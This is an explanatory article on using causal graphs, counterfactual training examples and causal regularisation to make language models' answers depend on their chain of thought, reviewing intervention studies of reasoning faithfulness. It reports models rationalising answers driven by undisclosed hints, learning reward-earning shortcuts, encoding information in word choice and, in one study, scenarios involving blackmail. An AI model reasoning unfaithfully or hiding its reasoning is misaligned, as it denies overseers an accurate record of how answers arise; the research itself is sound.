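# Counterfactual training examples and causal regularisation for making language models use causal structure

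## What does it mean for a language model to follow a causal graph?

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it first on a very large body of text, and then on examples or rewards that teach it to answer questions and follow instructions. Both stages score only what the model writes, not how it reached its answer, and models often reach answers in ways that nobody intended. They may rely on a hint in the prompt or on a phrase that happened to go with one answer in the training data, or their answer may already be determined before they write out any reasoning.

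Counterfactual training examples and causal regularisation are meant to stop a model from using those routes. A counterfactual training example is a copy of an existing item with one thing changed, paired with the correct response to the changed version. A causal regulariser is a term added to the training loss, the number that training reduces. The term grows when the model reacts to a change that should not matter, or fails to react to one that should. Both techniques require an account of what should depend on what, usually given as a causal graph.

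### Variables, arrows and interventions

Suppose a user gives a language model this word problem: "Tom has 20 stamps and his aunt gives him 8 more. How many does he have? I think it's 27." The model writes "20 + 8 = 28" and answers 28. This example has four variables: the numbers in the problem, the user's guess, the written reasoning (the chain of thought) and the answer. A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another when the first is a direct cause of the second. *Causal Models* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that whether a cause is direct depends on the choice of variables, because adding a variable in between can make a direct cause indirect.

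Most people would want the graph to be problem → reasoning → answer, with no arrow leaving the guess. The reasoning is then a mediator, because the problem influences the answer through it. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable that has causes in the graph. Here the reasoning equals the sum worked out from the numbers, and the answer equals the last figure in the reasoning.

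To intervene on a variable is to set its value directly, replacing its own equation and leaving the others unchanged. The encyclopedia's example is a gas grill, where the flame depends on the gas and the igniter. Someone who pours in kerosene and lights it with a match sets the flame regardless of both. This affects how the meat cooks but not the position of the gas knob, because effects run only along the arrows. In the stamps example, we can overwrite the reasoning with "20 + 8 = 31" and let the model finish. If the answer comes from the reasoning, it will be 31, so a wrong answer here is a sign of the intended structure.

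In a rival graph, the problem is a common cause of the reasoning and the answer, with no arrow between those two. The model gets 28 straight from the numbers, and the written sum only accompanies it. Reasoning and answer still agree almost every time, so a reader of the transcript cannot tell this graph from the intended chain. Overwriting the reasoning distinguishes them, because in the rival graph the answer stays at 28. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, make the general point that different causal structures can produce the same observations and still respond differently to interventions.

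A counterfactual question is about one particular case, such as whether the model's answer in this run would have been different if the user had guessed 30. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) gives a three-step method for answering such questions: infer the background conditions from what happened, replace the variable's equation with the new value, and run the altered causal model forward. Doctors cannot check the result for an individual patient, because they cannot both treat and not treat the same person. With a language model, the background conditions are the rest of the prompt and the random draws that pick each token, so anyone who has kept both can run the case again with one edit.

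The guess could affect the answer directly or through the model's reasoning, and Pearl's definitions separate these two effects. The direct effect is how much the answer changes when we add the guess to the prompt but keep the reasoning the model would have written without it. The indirect effect is how much the answer changes when we leave the guess out but insert the reasoning the model would have written with it.

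### Why a right answer leaves the route open

Ordinary training seldom includes such edits. In both the first stage and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to imitate given responses, the loss is the sum of the negative log probabilities the model assigns to each correct next token. Suppose the fine-tuning data come from a homework forum whose users always guess right, so the stamp problem ends "I think it's 28". A model that adds the numbers and a model that copies the guess can assign the same probability to "28", and so have equal losses on this item and every other. Including the reasoning in the responses does not help, since a model can learn to write out the sum and still take its answer from the guess. The guess is a shortcut, or spurious correlation, because it goes with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it.

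Training may even favour the shortcut. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) derives this for the case where a shortcut and the causal feature receive comparable reward but the shortcut is much easier to learn. The model's internal representation then ends up with no information about the causal feature beyond what the shortcut supplies. The proof assumes this difference in difficulty, which is plausible for the stamps, where copying a number from the prompt looks easier than adding two numbers.

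*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a task in which training on the next-token loss creates the shortcut. Several paths lead out from a central node, and the model has to list the nodes on the one path that ends at a named goal. During training the model is given the correct path so far at every step, so from the second step on it can find the next node without planning, by looking up the single edge that leads onward. The only hard choice is the first step out of the centre, and it gets too little supervision for the model to learn it. The Transformer and Mamba, two quite different architectures, both failed on new graphs of the same kind they had trained on. The test score therefore exposed the shortcut in this task, whereas a model that copies guesses would pass any test drawn from the same forum.

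*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) concludes that the loss gives identical gradients for the shortcut and the causal target, so only evidence from interventions will help, not more data or a better architecture. This is a little too strict for the stamps, because some users on a real forum guess wrong, and each of those items provides some of the evidence an intervention would. But nobody has chosen how many of these items there are or which shortcuts they break.

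Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses to the same prompt. It makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. It measures both probabilities relative to those under a frozen copy of the starting model, which discourages the new model from drifting far. If the preferred response is always the one that ends in the right number, the pairs carry no more information about how to reach that number than single responses did.

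Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces to the DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3 papers of 2024, does not use example responses. The language model makes its own attempts, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the method, describes the advantage: a developer who can check an answer no longer has to demonstrate how to reach it. But the reasoning goes unchecked. In the formal set-up of *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), the reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise, whether or not the chain of thought is correct. A common version of the method, GRPO, takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the average for all attempts at the same prompt, and divides by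 the standard deviation. If three attempts out of four end in the right answer, 28, each of the three scores about +0.58 and the fourth −1.73. The three score the same even if one added the numbers, another copied the guess and the third wrote nonsense before a lucky last line.

That paper's title states a more hopeful thesis, which is partly right. Sound reasoning earns more reward over many prompts when it reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. The incentive to reason soundly fades when a shortcut is right just as often. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, found that such shortcuts were readily available to a small Qwen model trained on outcomes. They made it give final answers without any reasoning. On problems where its written solution had jumped to the right result without a derivation,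 the right answer was among its top 64 candidates 83% of the time, compared with 63% where it had reached the right answer through other kinds of faulty reasoning. They suspect that the model had memorised many of these answers in its first stage of training.

### What a counterfactual example adds

If we change the forum item so that the user guesses 27 but keep the label 28, a model that adds the numbers and a model that copies the guess no longer have the same loss. The model that adds and puts a probability of 0.99 on "28" has a loss of about 0.01 on that token, while the model that copies and puts a probability of only 0.001 on "28" has a loss of 6.9. The table shows three routes under this edit and two others.

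| Case | Answer taken from the reasoning | Answer computed straight from the problem | Answer copied from the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 8, guess 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Guess changed to 27 | 28 | 28 | 27 |
| Numbers changed to 20 and 9, guess still 28 | 29 | 29 | 28 |
| Reasoning overwritten with "20 + 8 = 31" | 31 | 28 | 28 |

Changing the guess or the numbers reveals whether a model copies the guess, but only editing the reasoning distinguishes the other two routes. An example can only distinguish routes that give different answers on it, so a model could in principle still learn to copy every guess that does not end in 7.

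The edited item can be used in any of the training methods. In SFT, it is one more response to imitate. In DPO, it becomes a pair in which the response ending in 28 is preferred to the one ending in 27. In RLVR, it is a prompt on which copying earns no reward.

A regularised loss adds a penalty based on the difference between two runs of the model: total loss = task loss + λ × penalty, where λ sets how much the penalty counts. For the stamps, the penalty could be the distance between the model's answer probabilities when the user guesses 27 and when the user guesses 30. This needs no label, because it measures only how closely the two agree. Full agreement is called counterfactual invariance. The task loss is still necessary, because a model that answered 28 to every question would be perfectly invariant.

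The same construction works with rewards. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) add two terms to the reward for a right answer. The first increases with how much the answer's probability shifts when they cut the reasoning short, and the second depends on whether another model can work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Accuracy matched that of plain RLVR, and the reasoning improved on both measures, though these were the measures that the training rewarded.

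### Three places for the graph

Some methods are concerned only with how features of the input affect the answer. The answer should depend on the numbers and not on the guess, but these methods don't constrain the computation in between. Such a method would provide robustness, meaning that answers stay correct when accidental patterns in the training data are absent from new data. Ordinary test scores are weak evidence of robustness. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) showed that one training procedure can produce many predictors that do equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in use, with examples from medical imaging, health records and language.

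Other methods use a graph that links the instruction (Z), the chain of thought (X) and the answer (Y), in Bao and colleagues' notation. The aim is faithful reasoning, meaning reasoning that a person can read as a record of what led to the answer. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the intended graph as Z → X → Y, and notes that a standard language model can use both the instruction and the reasoning when it produces its answer, so a direct arrow from Z to Y always remains possible. For reasoning models, which think before writing the chain of thought they present, *Correlation or Causation* (2025) adds that thinking as a further link.

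Researchers can roughly measure how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions for 12 open-weight reasoning models. When a sycophancy hint, such as an answer suggested by the user, changed a model's choice, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 53.9% of the time. This figure is uncertain because acknowledgement rates depend on how cases are classified. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates that spanned 12.9 percentage points.

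The graph can also describe the model's internal activations, the numbers that its units pass to one another. If we found such a graph, we would know what the network computes on the way to its output, for instance that some group of units holds the sum and that the answer depends on it.

A model can succeed in one of these places and fail in the others. The model that computes 28 directly from the problem gives the same answer whatever the user guesses, but its chain of thought has no effect on that answer. A model that writes "the user says 27 and is probably right", and therefore wrongly answers 27, has exactly the chain Z → X → Y. The guess affects the answer only through the reasoning, where anyone can read it.

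A network can also behave correctly without having the intended internal structure. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, describe a tiny network that computes "A and B" correctly on all four possible inputs. When they swapped internal values between inputs, its output matched the intended causal model in only 81.25% of cases. A single training update aimed at the mismatches raised this to 100% without changing the network's ordinary answers, so testing those answers could not have revealed the change. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) proves that, for any chosen time horizon, every network with feedback loops has a counterpart without loops that has the same input–output behaviour. In its worked example, recording one internal unit was enough to distinguish the two at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

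Examining a model's internals does not always show which causal graph it follows, either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested two candidate algorithms by intervening on the internals of a small network trained to compute "A or B but not both", and found perfect implementations of both algorithms.

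## How can one tell which causal graph lies behind a model's answer?

Written reasoning is easier to intervene on than a network's internal activations, because anyone can edit the text and return it to the model. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues edited the prompt, adding worked examples that favoured a particular answer. The models gave the favoured answer, and their chains of thought justified it on other grounds without mentioning the examples. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, edited the chain of thought itself, for instance by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, and counted how often the answer changed. On some tasks it hardly ever did. They point out that reasoning does not necessarily cause an answer just because the model writes it first. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes a similar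 experiment by Gao, in which disrupting the logic of the reasoning often left the conclusion unchanged.

Bao and colleagues combined both kinds of edit in one test that produces a causal graph for a given model on a given task. They later used the same test to compare training methods, including RLVR, so those comparisons share its weaknesses.

### From edits to arrows

In one of the test's addition problems, the instruction Z tells the model to act as a maths teacher and add 625126 and 542611. The chain of thought X is the digit-by-digit working, and the answer Y is the total the model states at the end. The test checks only for arrows that point to the answer.

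Bao and colleagues test for an arrow from the chain of thought (X) to the answer (Y) by keeping the instruction fixed and replacing the chain. They use either a fully correct chain, available for four of their six tasks, or a corrupted copy of the model's own chain. They corrupt mathematics chains by replacing the numbers with random digits, and logic chains by negating the last third of the statements. If the answer comes from the chain, accuracy should rise with a correct chain and fall with a corrupted one.

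To test for an arrow from the instruction (Z) to the answer (Y), the researchers keep the chain of thought fixed and change the instruction. They either have GPT-4 reword it, for example by replacing a maths teacher with a chef or a detective, or insert a sentence such as "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong answer. Since the chain stays the same, any change in accuracy is a direct effect of the instruction. They run the test with the model's own chain and again with the correct chain.

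The average treatment effect (ATE) of each edit is the accuracy with the edit minus the accuracy without it. McNemar's test then checks whether the effect is statistically significant. It compares the number of items that went from right to wrong with the number that went from wrong to right, and ignores the rest. If chance would produce an imbalance at least that large less than 1% of the time, the graph gets an arrow for that edit. There are four possible graphs, because each of the two arrows can be present or absent.

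| Graph | Chain → answer | Instruction → answer | How Bao and colleagues interpret it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | yes | no | The model reasons its way to the answer | GPT-3.5 on GSM8K (school word problems) |
| Common cause | no | yes | The chain explains an answer the model already favours | GPT-3.5 on addition |
| Full connection | yes | yes | A mixture of reasoning and explaining | GPT-3.5 on multiplication |
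| Isolation | no | no | The answer comes straight from the question, or at random | GPT-4 on LogiQA (logic exam questions) |

GPT-3.5's results on six-digit addition show how the labels are assigned. The model's accuracy was 0.782 with its own chain of thought, 0.764 with a corrupted chain and 0.768 with a correct one. Neither difference from 0.782 was significant, so the graph has no arrow from chain to answer. Rewording the instruction lowered accuracy to 0.532, and suggesting a wrong total lowered it to 0.228. The wrong suggestion lowered accuracy to 0.198 even when the chain was entirely correct. The graph is therefore a common cause. On GSM8K, by contrast, corrupted chains lowered the same model's accuracy from 0.742 to 0.018, correct chains raised it to 1.000, and a wrong suggestion made no difference.

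Bao and colleagues ran the test on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 7B and 70B chat versions of Llama 2, using six tasks for each model. Of the 24 model-task pairs, 4 were classified as causal chains, 5 as common cause, 10 as full connection and 5 as isolation. All four causal chains came from the two OpenAI models, and GPT-4 had no more of them than GPT-3.5 despite being much more accurate. These models date from 2023, so the counts may not apply to current ones.

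If no arrow joins the chain of thought and the answer, the two should sometimes disagree, and on addition they often did. The working was wrong but the total right in 64.8% of GPT-3.5's responses and 74.4% of GPT-4's. Neither model had any mismatches in the GSM8K responses that the researchers checked. Between these extremes, the mismatch rate is only loosely related to the type of graph. GPT-4's multiplication is a causal chain according to the test but had mismatches in 17.8% of responses, whereas its ProofWriter results (deductive puzzles) are a full connection and had only 6.0%. In most of the multiplication mismatches, the working was correct but the product was wrong because the model left out a partial result or added the partial results incorrectly. Such errors can occur even when the answer depends on the chain of thought.

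### How firm are the arrows?

Z covers the whole prompt, but the test's edits never change the question itself. They only alter the wording around it or add a guess. The model that works out 28 directly from the stamps problem is a case of common cause, but if it also ignores the user's guess, the test would report isolation because neither edit changes its answer. A "common cause" result therefore means only that the model is sensitive to phrasing or to a suggestion.

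The arrows inferred for a task also depend on how many items it has. When Bao and colleagues suggested a wrong answer to GPT-3.5 and left its own chain of thought in place, accuracy fell by 0.017 on ProofWriter (a net loss of ten answers out of 600) and by 0.025 on FOLIO, another set of logic problems (five out of 204). Only the ProofWriter drop was significant. Even if five FOLIO answers got worse and none improved, the exact form of McNemar's test would give a probability of about 6%, so a drop of that size could not pass the 1% threshold. Passing it requires at least eight answers to change, which is 0.013 of ProofWriter but 0.039 of FOLIO. FOLIO's small size may partly explain why it was labelled a causal chain.

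*Correlation or Causation*, an extension the group published in 2025, keeps only the interventions with corrupted chains and wrong suggestions, and makes the suggestions only with the model's own chain in place. GPT-4's accuracies match in the two papers, but two of its six graphs differ. The table gives the change in GPT-4's accuracy under each edit, with an asterisk marking significant changes.

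| Edit | GSM8K | ProofWriter | Kept in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct chain | +0.052* | +0.285* | no |
| Corrupted chain | −0.016 | −0.082* | yes |
| Reworded instruction, own chain | −0.002 | 0.000 | no |
| Wrong suggestion, own chain | −0.002 | −0.005 | yes |
| Reworded instruction, correct chain | 0.000 | −0.007 | no |
| Wrong suggestion, correct chain | −0.006 | −0.060* | no |

On GSM8K, the only evidence for an arrow from chain to answer was that correct chains helped. Without that evidence, the graph changes from a causal chain to isolation. On ProofWriter, the only evidence for an arrow from instruction to answer was that a wrong suggestion did harm when the chain was correct. Without that evidence, the graph changes from full connection to a causal chain. Seven of the 24 pairs have a different graph in the extension, four of them for Llama 2 70B. GPT-3.5's graph for ProofWriter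 stays the same, but the only evidence for its arrow from instruction to answer is now the net loss of ten answers.

The new label for GSM8K, isolation, is hard to believe. The extension likens isolation to a model that has memorised its answers. But in tests by Bao and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 0.496 on GSM8K when told to answer directly, 0.946 with a chain of thought, and 0.932 with a corrupted chain. If the model had ignored the chain, it should have scored near 0.496 with the corrupted one too. More probably, it used the chain's intact words to see which calculations the problem needed and took the right numbers from the question.

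The 2024 method counted effects in the unexpected direction, and the extension fixes this by setting them to zero. For example, Llama 2 70B did worse at addition when given correct working than when using its own (0.332 against 0.458), and the 2024 method used this drop as one of two pieces of evidence for an arrow from the model's chain to its answer. The answer did respond to the chain, but hardly anyone would want to train a model to do worse when given correct working.

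Leaving out the correct chains also makes the test less informative for weak models. Llama 2 7B got about one in 500 three-digit multiplications right, so corrupted chains could hardly lower its accuracy, and only a helpful edit could have revealed an arrow. To compare models that start from different accuracies, the extension reports the drop in accuracy as a share of the largest drop possible. For GPT-3.5, this relative effect is 3.3% on ProofWriter and 4.3% on FOLIO. The graph still depends on the significance test, which gives an arrow for ProofWriter but not for FOLIO, despite FOLIO's larger relative effect.

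### Edits the model would not have written

Bao and colleagues chose their corruptions partly for their effectiveness. Negating statements at the beginning or in the middle of a logical chain made no significant difference, so they negated those at the end. When they mixed up names or changed the order of the steps, the model typically started a new line of reasoning instead of using the altered chain. An arrow from chain to answer therefore means only that the answer responds to the most effective edit they found. Lanham and colleagues note that the model almost always states its final answer at the end of the chain. A model that computed its answer early and then copied it from the last line would therefore respond to the same edit.

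If an edit to a model's reasoning leaves its answer unchanged, the answer may still depend on that reasoning, so omitting the arrow between them from the causal graph can be misleading. *Thought Branches* (2025) compared ways of changing one sentence in a model's reasoning, in scenarios where the model might resort to blackmail or report wrongdoing. Handwritten sentences, sentences from other models, and the model's own sentences from other contexts had effects close to zero, and the model often ignored them or soon overrode them. Having the model generate a different sentence at the same point had much larger effects, and for some targets blackmail or whistleblowing stopped entirely.

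Resampling also has a drawback, because it produces only chains that the model was fairly likely to write. The test requires a wrong step such as "20 + 8 = 31", and chains resampled on an easy sum would almost never include one.

Even when a model writes down an intermediate result, that result does not fully control its answer. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) tested moderately sized open models on tasks that require a structured intermediate result before a prediction. The predictions usually agreed with the models' own intermediate results but often failed to change when the researchers edited those results. Wrong edits disrupted predictions more easily than right edits corrected them. Bao and colleagues found the same asymmetry in GPT-3.5's multiplication, where corrupted reasoning chains lowered accuracy from 0.454 to zero but correct ones raised it only to 0.638.

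Imperfect edits are still better evidence than no edits. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT*, write the effect of one reasoning step on the next as an intervention, but they get its value by prompting a language model to score the step's impact out of 100. That score is the scoring model's judgement of the step, and it could be high even when the chain has no influence on the answer.

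One can also edit the prompt instead of the chain, as Turpin and colleagues did, and read what the model then writes. This avoids unnatural chains, and the prompts need not be contrived either. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary, neutrally worded questions and still found chains that rationalised an undisclosed bias and others that took clearly illogical shortcuts. Models that think before they answer did better but still showed both faults.

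For models of this kind, the outcome also depends on whether one treats the thinking or the answer text as the reasoning. Young searched both for keywords acknowledging a hint and found them in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the answer texts.

Tests of this kind measure whether the chain mentions a cause, not whether the answer depends on the chain. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It takes chains that a hint test had classed as unfaithful and replaces each with three dots. If the answer changes, the chain counts as faithful by this measure. But a hint might steer every step of a chain without appearing in it, and that chain would pass. The hint would affect the answer through the chain, but the chain would not show that the hint had influenced the model.

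### Dependence, difficulty and accuracy

How strongly a model depends on its chain of thought varies widely from task to task. Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each chain off after every sentence in turn, asked for an answer, and recorded how often it matched the answer after the full chain. They then plotted the match rate against the share of the chain kept and measured dependence as the area above the curve, which is zero if the answers always match. The area was 0.44 for AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and 0.02 for the easy version of ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, the chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on three science sets.

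Inserting mistakes into the chain produced almost the same ranking of tasks. In this test the model continued the chain after the mistake, so it had a chance to recover, which it does not have when Bao and colleagues replace the whole chain. How much the answers depended on the chain also had little to do with how much the chain improved accuracy. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, but the answers depended on the chain more than they did for any other task except AQuA.

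Larger models relied less on their chains of thought. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the 175-billion-parameter model. In a separate set of addition problems, this reliance fell as models got larger and as the sums got easier. Lanham and colleagues took this to mean that faithful reasoning may require choosing a less capable model.

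Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, doubted that conclusion. They examined the simple measure behind the comparison of model sizes, which is the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain:

unfaithfulness = (questions answered the same with and without a chain) / (all questions)

Bentham and colleagues computed this measure of unfaithfulness for three families of open models. Small models often scored high because they favoured one option letter whatever the question was. To correct for this, the researchers divided the measure by how often a model, answering without a chain of thought, kept the same letter after the options were shuffled. The correction made the small models look far less unfaithful. It also made more accurate models appear less faithful, with accuracy accounting for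 74% of the variation in the measure, up from 2.5% (R² = 0.025) before the correction.

Lanham and colleagues report 96% accuracy on the easy ARC questions with a chain of thought and 96% without one. The model must therefore have been right both ways on at least 92% of the questions, giving the same answer each time. At most 8% of its answers could have changed, however it arrived at them.

The measure may still be right about dependence despite the correlation. A capable model may really need its chain less, and agreement between the two answers is some evidence of that. But dependence is different from faithfulness. A model could go through the same steps internally whether or not it writes them down, and report them accurately when it does. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning that comes after the conclusion can still be faithful, and they acknowledge that they had no independent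 view of the model's real reasoning to compare with the chain.

Human judgements of faithfulness also correlate with accuracy, but in the opposite direction. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, tested automatic measures on chains of thought that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful. Of the chains labelled unfaithful, 69% ended in a wrong answer. Guessing that a chain is unfaithful whenever its answer is wrong scored 0.696, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No purpose-built measure did better, although a language model acting as judge reached 0.782.

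The purpose-built measures had some value among chains with correct answers, scoring 0.63 to 0.67, but none was detectably better than chance among those with wrong answers. The labels are not ground truth either, since the annotators, like Lanham and colleagues, could not see the computation. But the result is a warning for anyone who reports a better faithfulness score after training a model, because a change in accuracy alone can change the score and can move two measures in opposite directions. A fair comparison would look at correct and incorrect answers separately.

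### Does the task need a chain at all?

On six-digit addition, GPT-3.5 scored 0.962 when Bao and colleagues told it to give the total directly, and 0.674 when it wrote out the working first. A model that adds more reliably without written working gains little by using it, so the common-cause graph may reflect the task as much as the model. GPT-4 also did no better on LogiQA with a chain of thought (0.688) than without one (0.702), which makes the isolation graph plausible for that task.

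Some tasks, however, require a chain of thought no matter how much a model is trained. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) derive this from how a transformer computes. The network produces each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers. A longer prompt gives each layer more to process but doesn't add layers. In complexity theory, one pass is a constant-depth circuit. The model can perform more successive steps only by writing a token, reading it back in and running the network again, as it does when it writes a chain of thought.

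He and colleagues define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any constant-depth circuit of reasonable size can reach on it. They then consider replacing a finished chain of thought with text that does not depend on its content, such as a row of dots or a restatement of the question. Producing the replacement takes a fixed number of steps, and the answer takes one more pass. Each of these stages has constant depth, so the whole process does too, and its accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. This holds for every transformer, regardless of its training. It also fits an earlier result of Lanham and colleagues, whose model gained no accuracy when dots replaced its reasoning.

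Their main test case gives the model a list of rotations of an object that has 60 possible orientations, and asks for the final orientation. For long lists, the ceiling on accuracy is no better than guessing, or 1 in 60. This result assumes that constant-depth circuits are weaker than circuits whose depth grows slowly with the input. Small transformers trained to write down each orientation in turn solved lists of every length up to 128 rotations. When He and colleagues replaced the models' chains with filler, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, close to the 0.0167 expected from guessing. Models trained without a chain could solve short lists, and those with more layers could solve longer ones. A two-layer model's accuracy had collapsed by 16 rotations, while an eight-layer model still scored 0.886 at 64.

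The theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, and on inputs of ordinary size a model may fail without its chain for other reasons. He and colleagues gave the rotation task in words to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The largest scored 0.62 on four rotations with its full chain, and none of the models scored above 0.030 without one. But they did equally badly on two variants that a constant-depth circuit can solve. The low scores therefore reflect what these models have learned to do in a single pass rather than a limit on what a single pass can compute.

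For most practical tasks, nobody knows the most a model could achieve without its chain of thought, and only experiments can show how much the chain contributes. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, replacing the chain with filler lowered the accuracy of four open reasoning models by 52 to 60 percentage points. They still solved between 13% and 33% of the problems, and the largest model solved the most. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, the replacement lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 82 percentage points.

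When Qwen3-32B was given only the first quarter, half or three quarters of the reasoning chain, it solved 13.3%, 33.3% and 60.0% of the AIME 2024 problems. The kept part already contained the answer in 15.8%, 38.3% and 68.3% of cases, so accuracy closely tracked how often the answer was already in the text. Truncation therefore shows when the answer becomes available to copy, but reveals little about which earlier steps produced it.

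The causal graph may contain an arrow from chain to answer even when the model can solve the task without a chain. GPT-3.5 multiplied three-digit numbers slightly more accurately without a chain (0.542) than with one (0.450), yet corrupting the chain reduced its accuracy to zero. When a task does need a chain, the theorem by He and colleagues requires the chain to carry information that the answer needs, but people don't have to be able to read that information. A model could in principle encode it in word choice or punctuation. Lanham and colleagues tested for this by having a second model reword the chains without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost every task, so for the model they tested, the useful information was in the meaning of the sentences.

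## Does ordinary training move models towards the intended graph?

Causal training takes extra work because someone has to decide what should depend on what and then make the edits. It is worth doing only where ordinary training falls short, which researchers can find out by running editing tests on a model before and after ordinary training. Ordinary training has moved the model towards the intended graph if edits to its chain of thought affect its final answer more than before, or if suggested answers and rewordings of the prompt affect it less.

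### Worked examples, fine-tuning and preference training

The simplest change is to put solved examples in the prompt, which involves no training. When Bao and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5, the average effect of the chain of thought on accuracy rose from 0.208 with no examples to 0.251 with two, and was about 0.23 with four or eight. The average effect of the instruction fell from 0.122 to between 0.049 and 0.065. This fall came entirely from addition, where the effect dropped from 0.408 to 0.104 with two examples and stayed low. The simple average over the other five tasks rose from 0.037 without examples to 0.064 with eight, because the examples made the model more sensitive to the instruction on two sets of logic problems.

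To study the effect of training, they compared three versions of the open model Mistral-7B: the base model, the model after SFT on instructions, and the model after further training with DPO. The base model cannot reliably follow instructions, so the prompts for all three versions included the same four solved examples.

| Version of Mistral-7B | Chain → answer | Instruction → answer | Accuracy |
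|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.204 | 0.111 | 0.313 |
| After SFT | 0.179 | 0.156 | 0.300 |
| After SFT and DPO | 0.138 | 0.066 | 0.275 |

SFT moved both effects in the wrong direction, raising the instruction's and lowering the chain's. DPO then lowered both, which is an improvement only for the instruction. But accuracy fell at each stage, which left less accuracy for the edits to remove. On the relative scale of *Correlation or Causation*, the chain's effect is 39.9% for the base model, 32.4% after SFT and 30.1% after DPO, so most of the drop comes from SFT.

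The benefit of DPO is doubtful too. On the relative scale, the instruction's effect halves between SFT and DPO, from 39.4% to 19.7%. Most of this drop comes from addition, where the SFT version lost all of its few right answers when given a wrong suggestion and the DPO version lost none. Without addition, the average effect falls from 27.3% to 23.7%. These results also come from a single series of models, tuned for general conversation, and other SFT recipes may act differently.

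### Reasoning models and distillation

*Correlation or Causation* applied the test to five ordinary models and five reasoning models, with six tasks each. It found a causal chain in 9 of 30 cases (30%) for the ordinary models and 19 of 30 (63%) for the reasoning models. The two groups differ in much more than training. The ordinary group includes the small Llama 2 model from 2023, which had no causal chains, and four of the five ordinary models were tested on school problems from GSM8K instead of the competition problems from MATH-500 used for the reasoning models.

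A fairer comparison uses three 32-billion-parameter models built from the same base model. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model, had three causal chains, and so did R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The latter was trained by distillation, a form of SFT in which a smaller model imitates the reasoning of a stronger one, in this case DeepSeek-R1. QwQ-32B, trained almost entirely with RLVR, had five.

The paper concludes that distillation raises accuracy without improving the causal structure. The number of tasks that were causal chains supports this. It stayed at three, because addition and MATH-500 became causal chains while multiplication and the logic puzzles of ProofWriter stopped being so. The effect sizes support the conclusion less clearly. A wrong suggestion reduced the ordinary model's accuracy by 5.3% on average and the distilled model's by only 2.5%. On multiplication, the effect that produced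 the extra arrow was only 2.3%. A highly accurate model has few answers that change by chance, so even a small loss can be statistically significant.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, also credit reinforcement learning for models' reliance on their reasoning. They deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time and counted how often the answer changed. For OpenAI's o4-mini, it changed 74–88% of the time on five of six tasks, against less than 18% for most general-purpose models. But these models come from different companies and differ in nearly every other way too. The paper also counts two DeepSeek-R1 models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, as products of reinforcement learning, but they appear to be distilled versions. If so, their scores of 91% and 93% on GSM8K are evidence that distillation produces this reliance.

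*Correlation or Causation* put random content into DeepSeek-R1's thinking but kept the reasoning the model presented afterwards. Accuracy on addition fell only from 0.996 to 0.994. Random content in the presented reasoning lowered it to 0.278. The thinking had no significant direct effect on the answer in any of the six tasks, so any influence it had must have passed through the presented reasoning.

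### What outcome rewards change

Comparisons between finished models cannot isolate the effect of RLVR, so the researchers also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct themselves on mathematics problems, using GRPO, the common form of RLVR. Average accuracy rose only from 0.59 to 0.62, but the number of causal chains rose from one out of six to four out of six. The table shows how much each edit reduced the model's accuracy, with arrows that did not reach significance in brackets.

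| Task | Corrupted chain, before → after | Wrong suggestion, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 69.3% → 93.8% | 7.2% → 20.4% |
| Multiplication | 72.3% → 72.4% | 6.3% → 9.0% |
| MATH-500 | 90.2% → 72.9% | 13.1% → (0%) |
| ProofWriter | 49.9% → 39.2% | 11.2% → (1.5%) |
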